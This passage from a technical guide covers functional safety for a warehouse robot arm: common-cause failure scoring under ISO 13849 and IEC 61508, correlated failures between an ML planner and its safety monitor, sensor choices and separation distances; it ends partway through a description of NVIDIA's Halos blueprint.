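Machine builders are more likely to use Annex F of ISO 13849-1, which is much shorter than the IEC 61508 method. It lists eight measures worth a total of 100 points. A design needs at least 65, and each measure earns either full points or none. The requirement applies to Categories 2, 3 and 4, the architectures with a second channel or a separate test channel.

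The simplified procedure in ISO 13849 for estimating PFH assumes a β of 2 per cent for any design that passes. Unlike in IEC 61508, a score of 100 gives the same β as a score of 65. The procedure has no higher β for a design that scores 60, so the designer has to add measures until it passes.

The current edition of ISO 13849-1 dates from 2023. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, designers usually assess measures against common-cause failure for each subsystem, because the measures can differ between subsystems. In layout B of the warehouse arm, the two cores of the safety island could earn a good score as the logic subsystem, but that score cannot make up for the cameras, which belong to the sensor subsystem. Designers must document the assessment, which must also consider foreseeable faults and misuse.

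Environmental measures carry 35 of the 100 points, as many as separation and diversity together. The largest single item, worth 25, covers electromagnetic interference and contamination. DGUV describes a new annex with four ways to show immunity to interference. One is another points table, with 23 measures worth 10 to 30 points each, and a two-channel system needs 280 points. Under another new note, designers can protect a system from overvoltage with external filters or shielding when the components lack enough protection. On the warehouse arm, a filter between the shared battery and the safety controller could do this.

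### Layouts A and C on the ISO table

To compare the layouts, a designer can treat the planner's cameras and processor as one channel and the monitor's path as the other. In layout A the second channel is the same cameras and processor, and in layout C it is the laser scanner and safety controller. The resulting score can't be used to claim a performance level, but it shows which points a layout loses by sharing components.

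The scores assume the designer has done everything else well: the cables in layout C run separately, voltage and temperature limits protect both paths, and the robot has passed its environmental tests.

| Measure | Points available | Layout A | Layout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of the signal paths | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overcurrent, overheating and similar | 15 | 15 | 15 |
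| Well-tried components | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure analysis used in the design | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Designers trained in common-cause failure | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Protection against electromagnetic interference and contamination | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Resistance to temperature, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** | **95** |

Layout A loses all 35 points for separation and diversity. Both layouts lose the points for well-tried components, because the 2023 edition does not count complex components as well-tried and the planner's processor is complex.

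Layout A fails by only five points. If an assessor accepted its components as well-tried, it would score exactly 65 and pass with a β of 2 per cent, although its two "channels" are the same cameras and the same chip. The true β would be close to 100 per cent, since nearly every processor failure would stop both channels. A competent assessor would still reject the layout, because Categories 3 and 4 require that a single fault not cause the loss of the safety function, and layout A violates that rule whatever its score. The table cannot detect a shared component by itself, because it assumes that the designer has already established that there are two channels.

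Layout C's 95 points also deserve some caution. The scanner and cameras still share a battery and a base. The table gives full marks for protection against voltage dips and vibration if the designer has followed the relevant standards, but those marks don't cover a collision hard enough to knock both sensors out of line, or a braking distance that one engineer measured with an empty gripper.

### Markov formulas for unequal channels

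The fixed 2 per cent limits designers who have reason to use another value. ISO (2026) published an alternative in March 2026, the technical report ISO/TR 13849-3, which gives PFH formulas for single-channel and two-channel architectures. The formulas come from Markov models, which describe a system as a set of states and the rates at which it moves between them.

For the two scanners, the states are "both work", "one has failed unnoticed" and "both have failed". Independent failures move the pair from the first state to the second at a rate of 2(1 − β)λ, and common causes move it straight from the first to the third at βλ. From the second state, any failure of the remaining scanner leads to the third, at rate λ. A test returns the pair to the first state. If failures are rare, this model gives the same PFH as the formula derived above.

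When channels have unequal failure rates, a common workaround is to put the geometric mean of the rates into the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that this may give unrealistic results if the rates are of different orders of magnitude. Suppose a camera channel fails dangerously at 10⁻⁴ per hour and a scanner channel at 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean is 10⁻⁵, so with β at 20 per cent the model gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ common-cause failures per hour. That is twice the scanner's total dangerous failure rate, which is impossible because every common-cause failure includes a scanner failure.

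According to IBF Solutions' *The new Technical Report ISO/TR 13849-3:2026* (2026), the formulas handle unequal channels without this averaging and allow individual β values, different test rates and mission times other than the standard's 20 years. They cover only PFH, and ISO 13849-1 still governs architecture, software and measures against systematic failures. Designers also still need a source for β, and if that value is too low, the calculated PFH will be too low as well.

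### Common-cause failures in Norwegian field data

Few industries have enough records to test the usual values. One of the better sources is a review of about 12,000 maintenance notifications by Hauge and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. They classified failures as independent or dependent, using the failure descriptions and discussions with staff at the installations. They counted the dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics had not detected, and how many of these belonged to a common-cause event.

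| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | In a common-cause event | Suggested β | β in the 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 (24%) | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 (23%) | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 (52%) | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 (22%) | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 (27%) | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 (29%) | 15% | 7% |
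| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 (29%) | 15% | 6% |

The suggested values are two to four times those in the handbook the industry had been using, but they are well below the raw share of failures in common-cause events. The team therefore did not choose the most pessimistic interpretation of its data.

All seven suggested values, which reflect average experience at these installations, are above 10 per cent, the highest β that the IEC 61508 table gives for sensors and final elements, even if a designer answers "no" to every question. In the scanner example, raising β from 7 to 15 per cent, as Hauge and colleagues did for gas and fire detectors, raises the PFH from 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ and moves the pair from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

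These numbers may not apply to a robot. The equipment is offshore, where valves and fire dampers suffer from corrosion and dirt that a warehouse scanner is not exposed to. The study counted components in the same group that failed from the same cause within a specified time, whether or not they were redundant channels of one function. Results also varied widely between installations. Some had no common-cause events for certain equipment, and others had an excessive share.

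The number of events is modest, with 211 of the 795 dangerous undetected failures occurring in common-cause events. The older β values had less evidence behind them, however. Hauge and colleagues write that these generally came from expert judgement and the nuclear industry, not from operating data in the petroleum industry. Robots that work among people have no comparable data set, so a designer who assumes a β of 2 per cent for two sensors on one base should show why they are so much less prone to common-cause failure than gas detectors on an oil platform. Without such evidence, the designer should at least check whether the SIL claim still holds at a β of 10 or 15 per cent.

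### Criticism of the question weights

Rausand and Lundteigen find the scores in Annex D somewhat arbitrary, and the standard does not explain them. They also find many of its questions ambiguous, even for the equipment's designers. One question is whether all components are conservatively rated, for example by a factor of two or more, which is hard to answer for a circuit board with hundreds of parts. Diversity earns a lot of credit, although some industries avoid it because different equipment adds complexity and makes maintenance errors more likely.

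They also criticise the method for giving little reward for improvement. A sensor subsystem that improves from 46 points to 69 keeps the same β of 5 per cent, while one more point lowers it to 2 per cent. A designer under pressure has an incentive to find that last point but none to go beyond it.

Unexplained weights go back at least to Humphreys' 1987 checklist, which grades eight factors from worst to best and divides the total by 50,000 to get β. This gives a β of 0.30 if every factor has the worst grade and 0.001 if every factor has the best. These limits also came from expert judgement, but the range is wide enough to include the SINTEF values. Humphreys gave the heaviest weight to operating procedures.

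*Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) compared the defences in IEC 61508 with historical railway safety data and found that operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failures, whereas the standard emphasises design. More than half of the standard's 37 questions concern physical design. On a robot, equivalent operational causes include a technician loading the same wrong calibration into both scanners or a cleaning routine scratching both scanners' windows, and the ISO 13849 table has no row for either.

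The thesis also contains the main defence of the IEC method, which is that its generic assumptions let engineers in many industries estimate β without detailed failure data for each system. Govardhan Rao considers the estimates often so conservative that they may lead to unnecessary and costly safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the SINTEF review, where every suggested β exceeded the method's maximum. The two come from different industries, and a questionnaire with one set of weights can be too strict for one industry and too lenient for another. For a new kind of machine with no failure history, it is safer to assume that the questionnaire may be too lenient.

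Hauge and colleagues replaced the general questions with separate checklists for shutdown valves, gas detectors and other equipment, drawing on the causes they had found. The user starts from the suggested β for their type of equipment and adjusts it according to which causes apply and how effective the local defences are. The starting β is based on observed failures, so the method only works where someone has collected data on them.

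Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, added 33 questions to the 37 in the IEC checklist. They argue that nobody can properly extend the checklist as it stands, because new questions can't be scored without knowing the basis for the existing scores. Most of their additions concern human factors and programmable controllers. Some would suit a robot well, such as whether each channel has its own data bus and whether the channels run separately developed embedded software.

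The proposed scoring method starts from a maximum β of 10 per cent where safety culture is strong, 20 per cent where it is moderate and 30 per cent where it is poor. Ratings of the individual defences determine what fraction of that maximum applies. This allows new questions to be added and β to be as high as SINTEF's values. But the three maximum values are also based on judgement and experience, so the proposal makes the method easier to extend but does not give it a firmer empirical basis.

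### Shared training data and shared blind spots

Suppose the warehouse arm has two monitor channels with separate cameras, processors and cables, all from different manufacturers. Each channel runs its own neural network for detecting people, but both networks were trained on the same images, none of which show crouching workers. This design could claim the points for separation and diversity on the ISO table and score 95. With λ at 10⁻⁶ and β at 2 per cent, its PFH would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, or one dangerous failure in about 4,000 years of continuous operation. If a worker crouches in the aisle once a month and neither network recognises the posture, the safety function fails once a month.

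Low sun has the same effect on two cameras in perfect working order, and the calculation leaves this out because no component has broken. λ is a rate of hardware failures, and β is a fraction of λ, so even a β of 100 per cent would only raise the PFH to 10⁻⁶. The environmental measures in both questionnaires cover whether heat, dust or interference can damage the equipment or disturb its signals, not whether the equipment can interpret the scene.

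IEC limits Annex D to hardware-related common-cause failures and leaves systematic ones to the standard's other requirements. Defenders of the standards can therefore fairly say that the questionnaires were never meant to detect gaps shared by two trained models. But code review cannot expose gaps in trained weights, and DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1:2023 has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. A designer may satisfy both the hardware score and the software clauses without having to compare the planner's training set with the safety function's.

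The questionnaires indirectly reduce shared blind spots when they reward sensors that use different physical principles. Replacing one camera with a laser scanner earns the diversity points and removes many shared blind spots, because the scanner doesn't need daylight or a learned model of what a person looks like. But the ISO table gives the same 20 points for using components from different manufacturers, which may not remove those blind spots.

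A more direct approach is to model the shared element as a separate item, as Hauge and colleagues recommend for common components. The draft of IEC 61508-6 moves toward this by classifying independence between safety-related systems and giving the example of a two-legged nursing robot whose layers of collision protection share functional elements. A designer could include a shared training set in such a model, with its own probability of causing both detectors to miss a person on each demand. Neither questionnaire provides that probability, which has to come from tests of both detectors on the same scenes.

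## Calculating the accident rate when planner and monitor fail together

The designer of the warehouse arm needs to know how often the arm will hit someone. An accident requires a demand and a missed response. If the planner creates *d* demands per hour and the monitor misses a fraction *m* of them, the accident rate is *d* × *m*. Hardware failures of the safety function add roughly its PFH, because when demands are frequent, one soon follows a failure. For the pair of laser scanners scored earlier, the PFH was 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, much smaller than the rates below.

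The formula is always correct if *m* is the monitor's miss rate in the situations that the planner's errors create. Developers usually have the monitor's miss rate on a general test set instead. The two rates are equal only if the planner's errors and the monitor's misses are independent. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) explain that people still multiply the separately measured figures for the planner and monitor because testing each part by itself takes much less work than measuring the accident rate directly, and because the argument appears to remain valid whenever the planner changes, but they call this solution illusory.

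A systematic failure can be given a probability, even though a detector that misses a scene once will miss it every time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that the fault is fixed but nobody can predict which scene will come next, so the failures still occur at random.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the planner moves the arm towards a person once per 100 hours, and the monitor misses one person in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the accident rate is 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one accident in about 11 years of continuous running.

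Now suppose that 5 per cent of the planner's errors come from images in which the monitor also misses the person half the time, perhaps because low sun has washed them out. The monitor misses one in 1,000 in the other 95 per cent. Its miss rate on demands is then

*m* = 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.026

The accident rate is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 26 times higher, or one accident every 160 days.

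A general test could easily fail to reveal this. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a washed-out image, those images add only 0.0005 to the monitor's overall miss rate, so the monitor could still meet its target of one in 1,000. These images matter because the planner's errors are concentrated in them.

The next table varies the share of planner errors that occur on difficult images. The last column assumes a monitor that is ten times better on ordinary images but still misses half the people in difficult ones.

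| Planner errors on difficult images | Accidents per hour | Compared with independence | Accidents per hour with the better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1× | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6× | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 26× | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 101× | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

With an overlap of 5 per cent, difficult images cause 96 per cent of the accidents, so improving the monitor on ordinary images can prevent at most 4 per cent of them. Halving the overlap to 2.5 per cent would nearly halve the accident rate. A second sensor that works in low sun would therefore prevent more accidents than another year of training on ordinary scenes.

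### The correlation formula

Engineers can also express the overlap as a correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always occur together. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the planner and the monitor fail in the same encounter with a person. Then

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the result under independence. The second is the covariance, which measures how far the two failures tend to coincide.

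If both probabilities are 10⁻³ and ρ is 0.1, the first term is 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 10⁻⁴. Joint failure is then roughly 100 times as likely as under independence, although most statisticians would call a correlation of 0.1 weak. When one system fails, the other also fails about 10 per cent of the time. For two equally reliable systems with rare failures, ρ is close to the fraction of failures they share, much like the beta factor for redundant channels.

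In the warehouse example, an even smaller correlation accounts for the 26-fold increase. If the arm meets ten people an hour, one planner error per 100 hours is one per 1,000 encounters, the same as the monitor's miss rate. The correlation ρ is then only 0.025.

A value of ρ, the correlation between planner and monitor failures, does not carry over from one pair of systems to another. If the planner fails in one encounter in 100 and the monitor in one in 10,000, ρ cannot exceed about 0.1, and at that value every miss by the monitor coincides with a planner error. Recording the monitor's miss rate on the planner's errors is safer, and that rate goes directly into the accident formula.

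Making both systems more reliable may reduce joint failures less than expected. If both failure probabilities fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ and ρ stays at 0.1, the joint probability falls only tenfold, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, rather than a hundredfold. The reduction could be even smaller. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) notes that a constant beta factor assumes common failures decline in step with the others, but they may be different in kind. In the worst case, improving the individual channels would not reduce common failures at all. He found little hard evidence either way.

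### The Eckhardt-Lee model

Two detectors can have correlated failures even if separate teams built them without communicating. Eckhardt and Lee showed why in a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programs that developers might write for a task, and defined θ(*x*) as the proportion that would fail on input *x*. Programs from separate teams are all more likely to fail on inputs with a high θ.

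For any given input, two separately developed programs fail independently, so the probability that both fail is θ(*x*)². The input itself varies, however, and the average over all inputs is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure probability of one program, and its square is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more likely than they would be under independence. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

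Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40 per cent of the time, and under another 60 per cent. If an experimenter picks the condition at random and tosses both, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of 25.

That gap is small because the conditions differ little, but the gap for rare failures can be very large. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which every program handles 99 per cent of demands correctly, and the proportion of programs that fail on each remaining demand ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single program fails on 0.58 per cent of demands on average. If programs failed independently, a pair would fail together on 0.0034 per cent of demands, but in the example they do so on 0.37 per cent. The second program therefore prevents about a third of the first one's failures,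 compared with more than 99 per cent if failures were independent.

Adding more versions does not eliminate correlated failures. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population in which the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail. Under those assumptions, a majority vote needs 17 versions to bring its failure probability below 10⁻⁹, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

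Experiments support the model's main claim. Littlewood and colleagues describe one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together clearly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But triples of versions deciding by majority vote were, on average, ten times more reliable than single versions, so the experiment is evidence against assuming independence but not against using a second version. Some triples were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to a particular design.

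The model cannot predict a particular pair's behavior either, because nobody knows θ for every input. A designer can make a partial estimate by sorting encounters into classes, such as normal light, low sun and crouching workers. For each class, the designer multiplies the planner's error rate by the monitor's miss rate, weights the product by how common the class is, and adds up the results. Littlewood and colleagues say that a regulator can use this sum to limit the reliability anyone may claim. The true probability of joint failure is usually higher, because some scenes within a class are harder than others.

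### Diversity by design and the Littlewood-Miller model

Separate teams with the same methods and data will tend to find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ₁ and θ₂, and the joint probability becomes

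P(both fail) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

Suppose that half of the arm's encounters with people happen in low sun and half in a dusty aisle. A camera misses 1.9 people per 1,000 in low sun and 0.1 in dust, while a scanner does the reverse, so each misses one person in 1,000 on average. Multiplying these averages, as if the misses were independent overall, gives a joint miss probability of 10⁻⁶. If the misses are independent only within each condition, the camera and scanner both miss with probability 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of that estimate, while two separately trained cameras with the same weaknesses both miss with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

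These numbers are invented too, and in real pairs each component rarely covers the other's weaknesses so well. A black jacket in a dark aisle, for example, might be difficult for both the camera and the scanner. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. In Littlewood's illustration, which uses hypothetical data on two types of hardware component, a mixed pair fails with probability 0.066, against 0.076 and 0.091 for the two pairs of a single type. The mixed pair is the best choice, but its failure probability is still more than twice the 0.029 that independence predicts.

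Diversity can also make a pair of detectors less reliable. If the only alternative to a good detector is a poor one, two separately developed versions of the good design may be more reliable than the mixed pair, even though the poor detector fails in different places. Without data on both detectors, the model supports choosing different methods of similar quality, but it can't be used to calculate the benefit.

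### When a better planner leaves its monitor with harder cases

The models so far treat the planner and monitor as fixed, but developers often retrain planners. In a SAFECOMP 2022 paper, Terrosi and colleagues used simulation to test how retraining the planner affects an unchanged monitor.

The experiments ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The controller, which plays the role of the planner, was a neural network that drove the car directly from sensor data. Its five versions, C1 to C5, came from different stages of training. The monitor used a simulated lidar, which the controller did not use, and software without machine learning. It estimated the distance and relative speed of obstacles ahead and braked if the car was about to hit one.

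The team ran each controller through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. They let the controller drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same run and let the monitor brake during the two seconds before the recorded crash. The monitor's coverage is the fraction of crashes it prevented in these replays. This is different from the diagnostic coverage of built-in hardware tests.

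Averaged over the four levels of traffic, the results were as follows.

| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| C2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| C3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| C4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| C5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

C5 was the safest controller by itself, but with the monitor added, the car was safer with C2 than with C5. The gap was largest with extra vehicles on the road, where C5 crashed 26 per cent less often than C2 without the monitor but 18 per cent more often with it. Terrosi and colleagues explain that training taught the controller to handle many situations that the monitor used to catch. Fewer hazards remained, but a larger share were too hard for the monitor.

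A developer who measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and applied it to C5 would have predicted a crash rate of 0.107 per kilometre. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39 per cent too low.

This happened with separate sensors and no machine learning in the monitor, so layout C is also subject to the effect. Suppose an early planner often drives toward workers standing in plain view, a case the scanner handles easily. A later version avoids those workers but still goes too fast past the ends of shelves, where a worker can step out inside the arm's braking distance. The scanner detects that worker, but the robot cannot stop in time. The monitor's miss rate on demands has therefore risen, although nobody has changed it.

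The simulated car was very immature and crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply to real vehicles. They trained one controller once, so the experiment cannot show how common the effect is. The simulated monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, which understates the risk on a real robot, where needless emergency stops might make the arm drop a load. Terrosi and colleagues regard the experiment as proof that the effect exists, and argue that a safety case cannot assume it is absent.

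### Why total risk can still fall

A car can be safer even when its monitor has lower coverage. From C1 to C5, coverage fell from 73 to 58 per cent, but crashes with the monitor running also fell by about a third, because the controller created far fewer hazards. With the monitor running, C5 had fewer crashes than C1 at every level of traffic, so a team choosing between them by coverage alone would have picked the more dangerous car.

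With monitor coverage *c* and hazard rate *d*, the accident rate is *d*(1 − *c*), so an update reduces accidents only if *d* falls by a larger factor than 1 − *c* rises. From C2 to C5, the share of crashes that got past the monitor (1 − *c*) rose from about 25 to 42 per cent. The controller needed to create about 40 per cent fewer hazards to compensate, but it created only 31 per cent fewer.

An update cannot increase the risk if the new planner errs only in situations where the old one also erred, and behaves no worse in them. The same monitor then faces a subset of the old demands. Its coverage may drop sharply, since the easy demands disappear first, but no new accident can occur.

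Retraining a neural network rarely gives such a clean improvement. C3 had more training than C2 and crashed more often. The most informative scenes are therefore those where the new planner errs and the old one did not. Whether the update is safe depends on the monitor's miss rate in those scenes.

### Limited credit for shared protection layers in IEC 61511

Process engineers use the same multiplication in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They start with the frequency of an initiating event, such as a control valve sticking open, and multiply it by each protection layer's probability of failing to respond. The result is valid only if the layers are independent of the initiating event and of each other. Measuring how strongly failures are correlated at every plant would be impractical, so the process industry's functional safety standard, IEC 61511, limits the risk reduction that an engineer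 may claim.

The main limit applies to the basic process control system, which runs the plant in normal operation and corresponds roughly to a robot's planner and computer. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, summarises the rules in a podcast. Clause 9.3 limits the risk reduction from a protection function in this system to a factor of ten. Clause 9.3.4 allows the control system to count for at most two items in one accident scenario, and clause 9.3.5 requires independence. Clause 9.4 requires an assessment of common causes. If a control system failure starts the event, that failure counts as one of the two items, so at most one other control function can be credited with reducing the risk.

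*Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, guidance for inspectors from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less as low integrity, or "sub-SIL". Because a function that shares the control system is limited to a factor of ten, it cannot be credited even as SIL 1 unless the designer builds it to the standard's requirements for safety systems.

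A protection layer gets no credit in the calculation if it depends on the same part that caused the event. If a failed level sensor makes the controller overfill a tank, an alarm that reads the same sensor will not sound, so multiplying by the alarm's usual failure probability would make the calculated accident rate too low.

IEC 61511 does not apply to warehouse robots, but a designer can borrow the reasoning. If the planner makes one error per 100 hours, the designer could credit the monitor in layout C, which has its own scanner and controller, with its full factor of 1,000, provided tests on the planner's errors support that figure. The accident rate would then be 10⁻⁵ per hour. The monitor in layout A would get a factor of ten at most, for a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, and no credit for errors that start in the shared cameras or processor. In layout B, the safety island would get credit against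 a processor failure but not against glare.

The limit of ten is a convention that does not depend on how much the two systems share. In the example where 5 per cent of planner errors occurred on difficult images, the monitor reduced risk by a factor of about 39, so a limit of ten would be cautious. With 20 per cent, the factor was 9.9, so ten would slightly overstate the protection. A designer without measurements can use ten as a ceiling for a monitor that shares parts with the planner, but the monitor may not reach it.

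Duplicating the control computer does not raise the ceiling. Ed Marszal of Kenexis makes this point about plant control systems, saying that a hot standby, a second controller that takes over when the first one fails, is not redundancy. A spare computer running the warehouse arm's planner and monitor would share the software faults of the first, as the standby unit on Ariane 501 did.

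## Choosing between safety-rated sensors and the planner's own cameras

The warehouse arm's designer can buy a safety-rated sensor that its manufacturer developed and tested for detecting people, run person-detection software on the images that the planner already receives, or use cameras mounted on the building. If the monitor shares the planner's cameras, the designer cannot claim that it protects against errors that start in those cameras.

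### Ways to detect a person

| Option | Physical principle | Product and rating | Main blind spots | Shared with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Times infrared pulses swept across one plane | SICK nanoScan3: PL d, SIL 2 | Anything above or below the plane | Base, battery, dirt |
| Radar | Measures echoes of radio waves and the movement of what reflects them | Inxpect safety radars: PL d, SIL 2 | People who keep still; areas behind metal | Base, battery |
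| Ultrasonic | Times echoes of sound pulses | Mayser USi: PL d | Soft clothing; surfaces that deflect sound | Base, battery |
| Capacitive | Measures how a body disturbs an electric field around the arm | Bosch APAS: PL d | Anything more than a few centimetres away | Arm, battery |
| Safety-rated 3D camera | Measures the distance to each point in view | SICK safeVisionary2: PL c; Veo FreeMove: PL d | Areas behind obstacles | Line of sight; mount and battery if on the robot |
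| Building cameras | Software finds people in video | Depends on the whole installation | Areas that no camera covers; people the software fails to recognise | Lighting, the link to the robot |
| Planner's cameras | Software finds people in video | Depends on the whole installation | Much the same as the planner's | Cameras, lighting, calibration |

Ratings belong to particular versions and settings, so a designer should confirm them on the current data sheet.

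A scanner on the warehouse arm's base typically sweeps a plane about 20 centimetres above the floor. It triggers a stop as soon as the shin of a worker crouching beside a pallet crosses that plane, but it does not detect a hand reaching into a shelf at chest height. The scanner therefore protects people from the moving base better than from the arm, which can reach beyond the base at any height.

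Radar works through dust that would interfere with a laser. But safety radars detect people mainly by their movement, so a worker standing still returns a weaker signal. Some products can detect movements as small as breathing. When the robot's base is moving, stationary objects such as shelves also move relative to the radar, which makes a person harder to pick out.

Ultrasonic sensors can detect glass and dark surfaces that light-based sensors handle badly. Capacitive sensors work only at very short range. If one detects a worker at 5 centimetres and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to stop, the arm and the worker must approach each other at less than 0.5 metres per second. People walk faster than that, so capacitive sensing suits an arm that moves slowly beside someone standing still.

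Safety-rated 3D cameras cover a volume rather than a single plane. Veo describes FreeMove as a system of up to eight such sensors around a fixed robot cell. Each sensor has two imagers, so the software can check every pixel, and a safety processor checks the two motherboards that handle the data. This duplication helps explain how a camera system could reach PL d, Category 3, but a mobile robot has less room for the duplicate hardware.

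Most of the rated sensors in the table emit their own signal, so they work in the dark. But sunlight contains infrared, which can weaken the signal of a 3D camera that depends on infrared light. If low sun through the loading door blinds the planner's cameras, the designer should test the new sensor at that door.

### How a sensor earns its rating

IEC 61496 covers devices that detect people without touching them, such as light curtains and scanners. It sorts them into types by how well they withstand their own faults. Laser scanners are Type 3, which supports claims up to PL d or SIL 2. A single fault must not stop a Type 3 device from protecting people.

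Part 3 of the standard sets the tests for scanners. A test laboratory places cylinders in the protective field, including one that reflects only about 2 per cent of the light, which is darker than most black clothing. A cylinder 70 millimetres across represents a leg. The scanner must detect the cylinders with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ throughout the field. A manufacturer can support this figure without millions of trials by measuring the spread of errors in the distance readings and adding a margin. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that a reading is off by more than five standard deviations in one direction is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

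Developers of a learned detector can't take this shortcut. Its misses come mostly from what is in the scene, so they have to count them. If it misses nothing in *n* independent encounters, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and showing one below 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ takes more than ten million. The encounters must also resemble those in which the planner errs, as the accident calculation showed.

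The scanner's figure applies only to objects in its field, so it doesn't cover a hand above the scan plane or a worker behind a pallet.

Scanners also test themselves while they run. They measure an internal reference to confirm that the laser and receiver work, and they check the front window for dirt. The robot can move only while two scanner outputs are both on, so a cut cable stops it. Self-tests like these provide the diagnostic coverage in the PFH calculation.

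Some sensors have no part of IEC 61496 written for them, so IEC published IEC TS 62998-1 in 2019. A manufacturer who uses this technical specification states which objects a sensor or combination of sensors must detect and in which environments, then produces evidence of how dependably it detects them in each one.

### The separation distance in ISO 13855

A sensor must detect a person early enough for the robot to stop. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

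S = K × T + allowances

K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time from detection to standstill, including the sensor's response, the logic, the message to the drives and the braking. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and T is 0.6 seconds, K × T is 0.96 metres.

The allowances can exceed that, because a person can lean forward over a low scan plane before their legs enter it. In the 2010 edition, the allowance for a horizontal plane is 1.2 metres minus 0.4 times the plane's height. At a height of 0.2 metres, the allowance is 1.12 metres, which makes the distance 2.08 metres.

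This calculation assumes the hazard stays in one place. If the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, the designer adds the distance it travels before stopping. With 0.2 seconds of delay and 0.4 seconds of even braking, that is another 0.6 metres, for a total of 2.68 metres.

The formula also accounts for detection time. If person-detection software takes 0.3 seconds longer than a scanner, the walking person covers another 0.48 metres and the robot another 0.45. The camera must then detect people almost a metre further away, or the robot must drive more slowly. NVIDIA's *Deploy AI Perception*, a setup guide for a camera-based safety system, notes that the camera model, its settings and its connection to the computer all affect the delay.

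### NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint

In June, NVIDIA (2026) launched Halos for Robotics, a package of computing hardware, safety software and inspection services. It includes the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, open-source software that monitors a workplace through cameras on the building. NVIDIA argues in *Robot Safety* that walls, loads and vehicles block a robot's own sensors, while cameras around the site can cover those areas and are already installed at many sites. A box in the warehouse arm's gripper would not block a ceiling camera in the same way.

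The main example is an autonomous forklift that loads a trailer. The software works in the following order:

1. Several cameras send video of the loading area to a computer.
2. Neural networks detect and track people and forklifts. The software turns their positions into events, such as a person crossing a virtual line at the trailer door or entering a marked zone. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* treats this perception stage as a separate product that the blueprint takes its data from.
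3. The Safety Event Integrator combines reports of the same event from different cameras and moments, and puts the most severe events first.
4. The Safety Decision Maker applies a set of rules to the events and sends a command to the forklift. According to NVIDIA's *Deploy the Safety Core*, this program can run on the main processor or, as an option, on the chip's safety island.
5. A receiver on the forklift's side acknowledges the command and acts on it.

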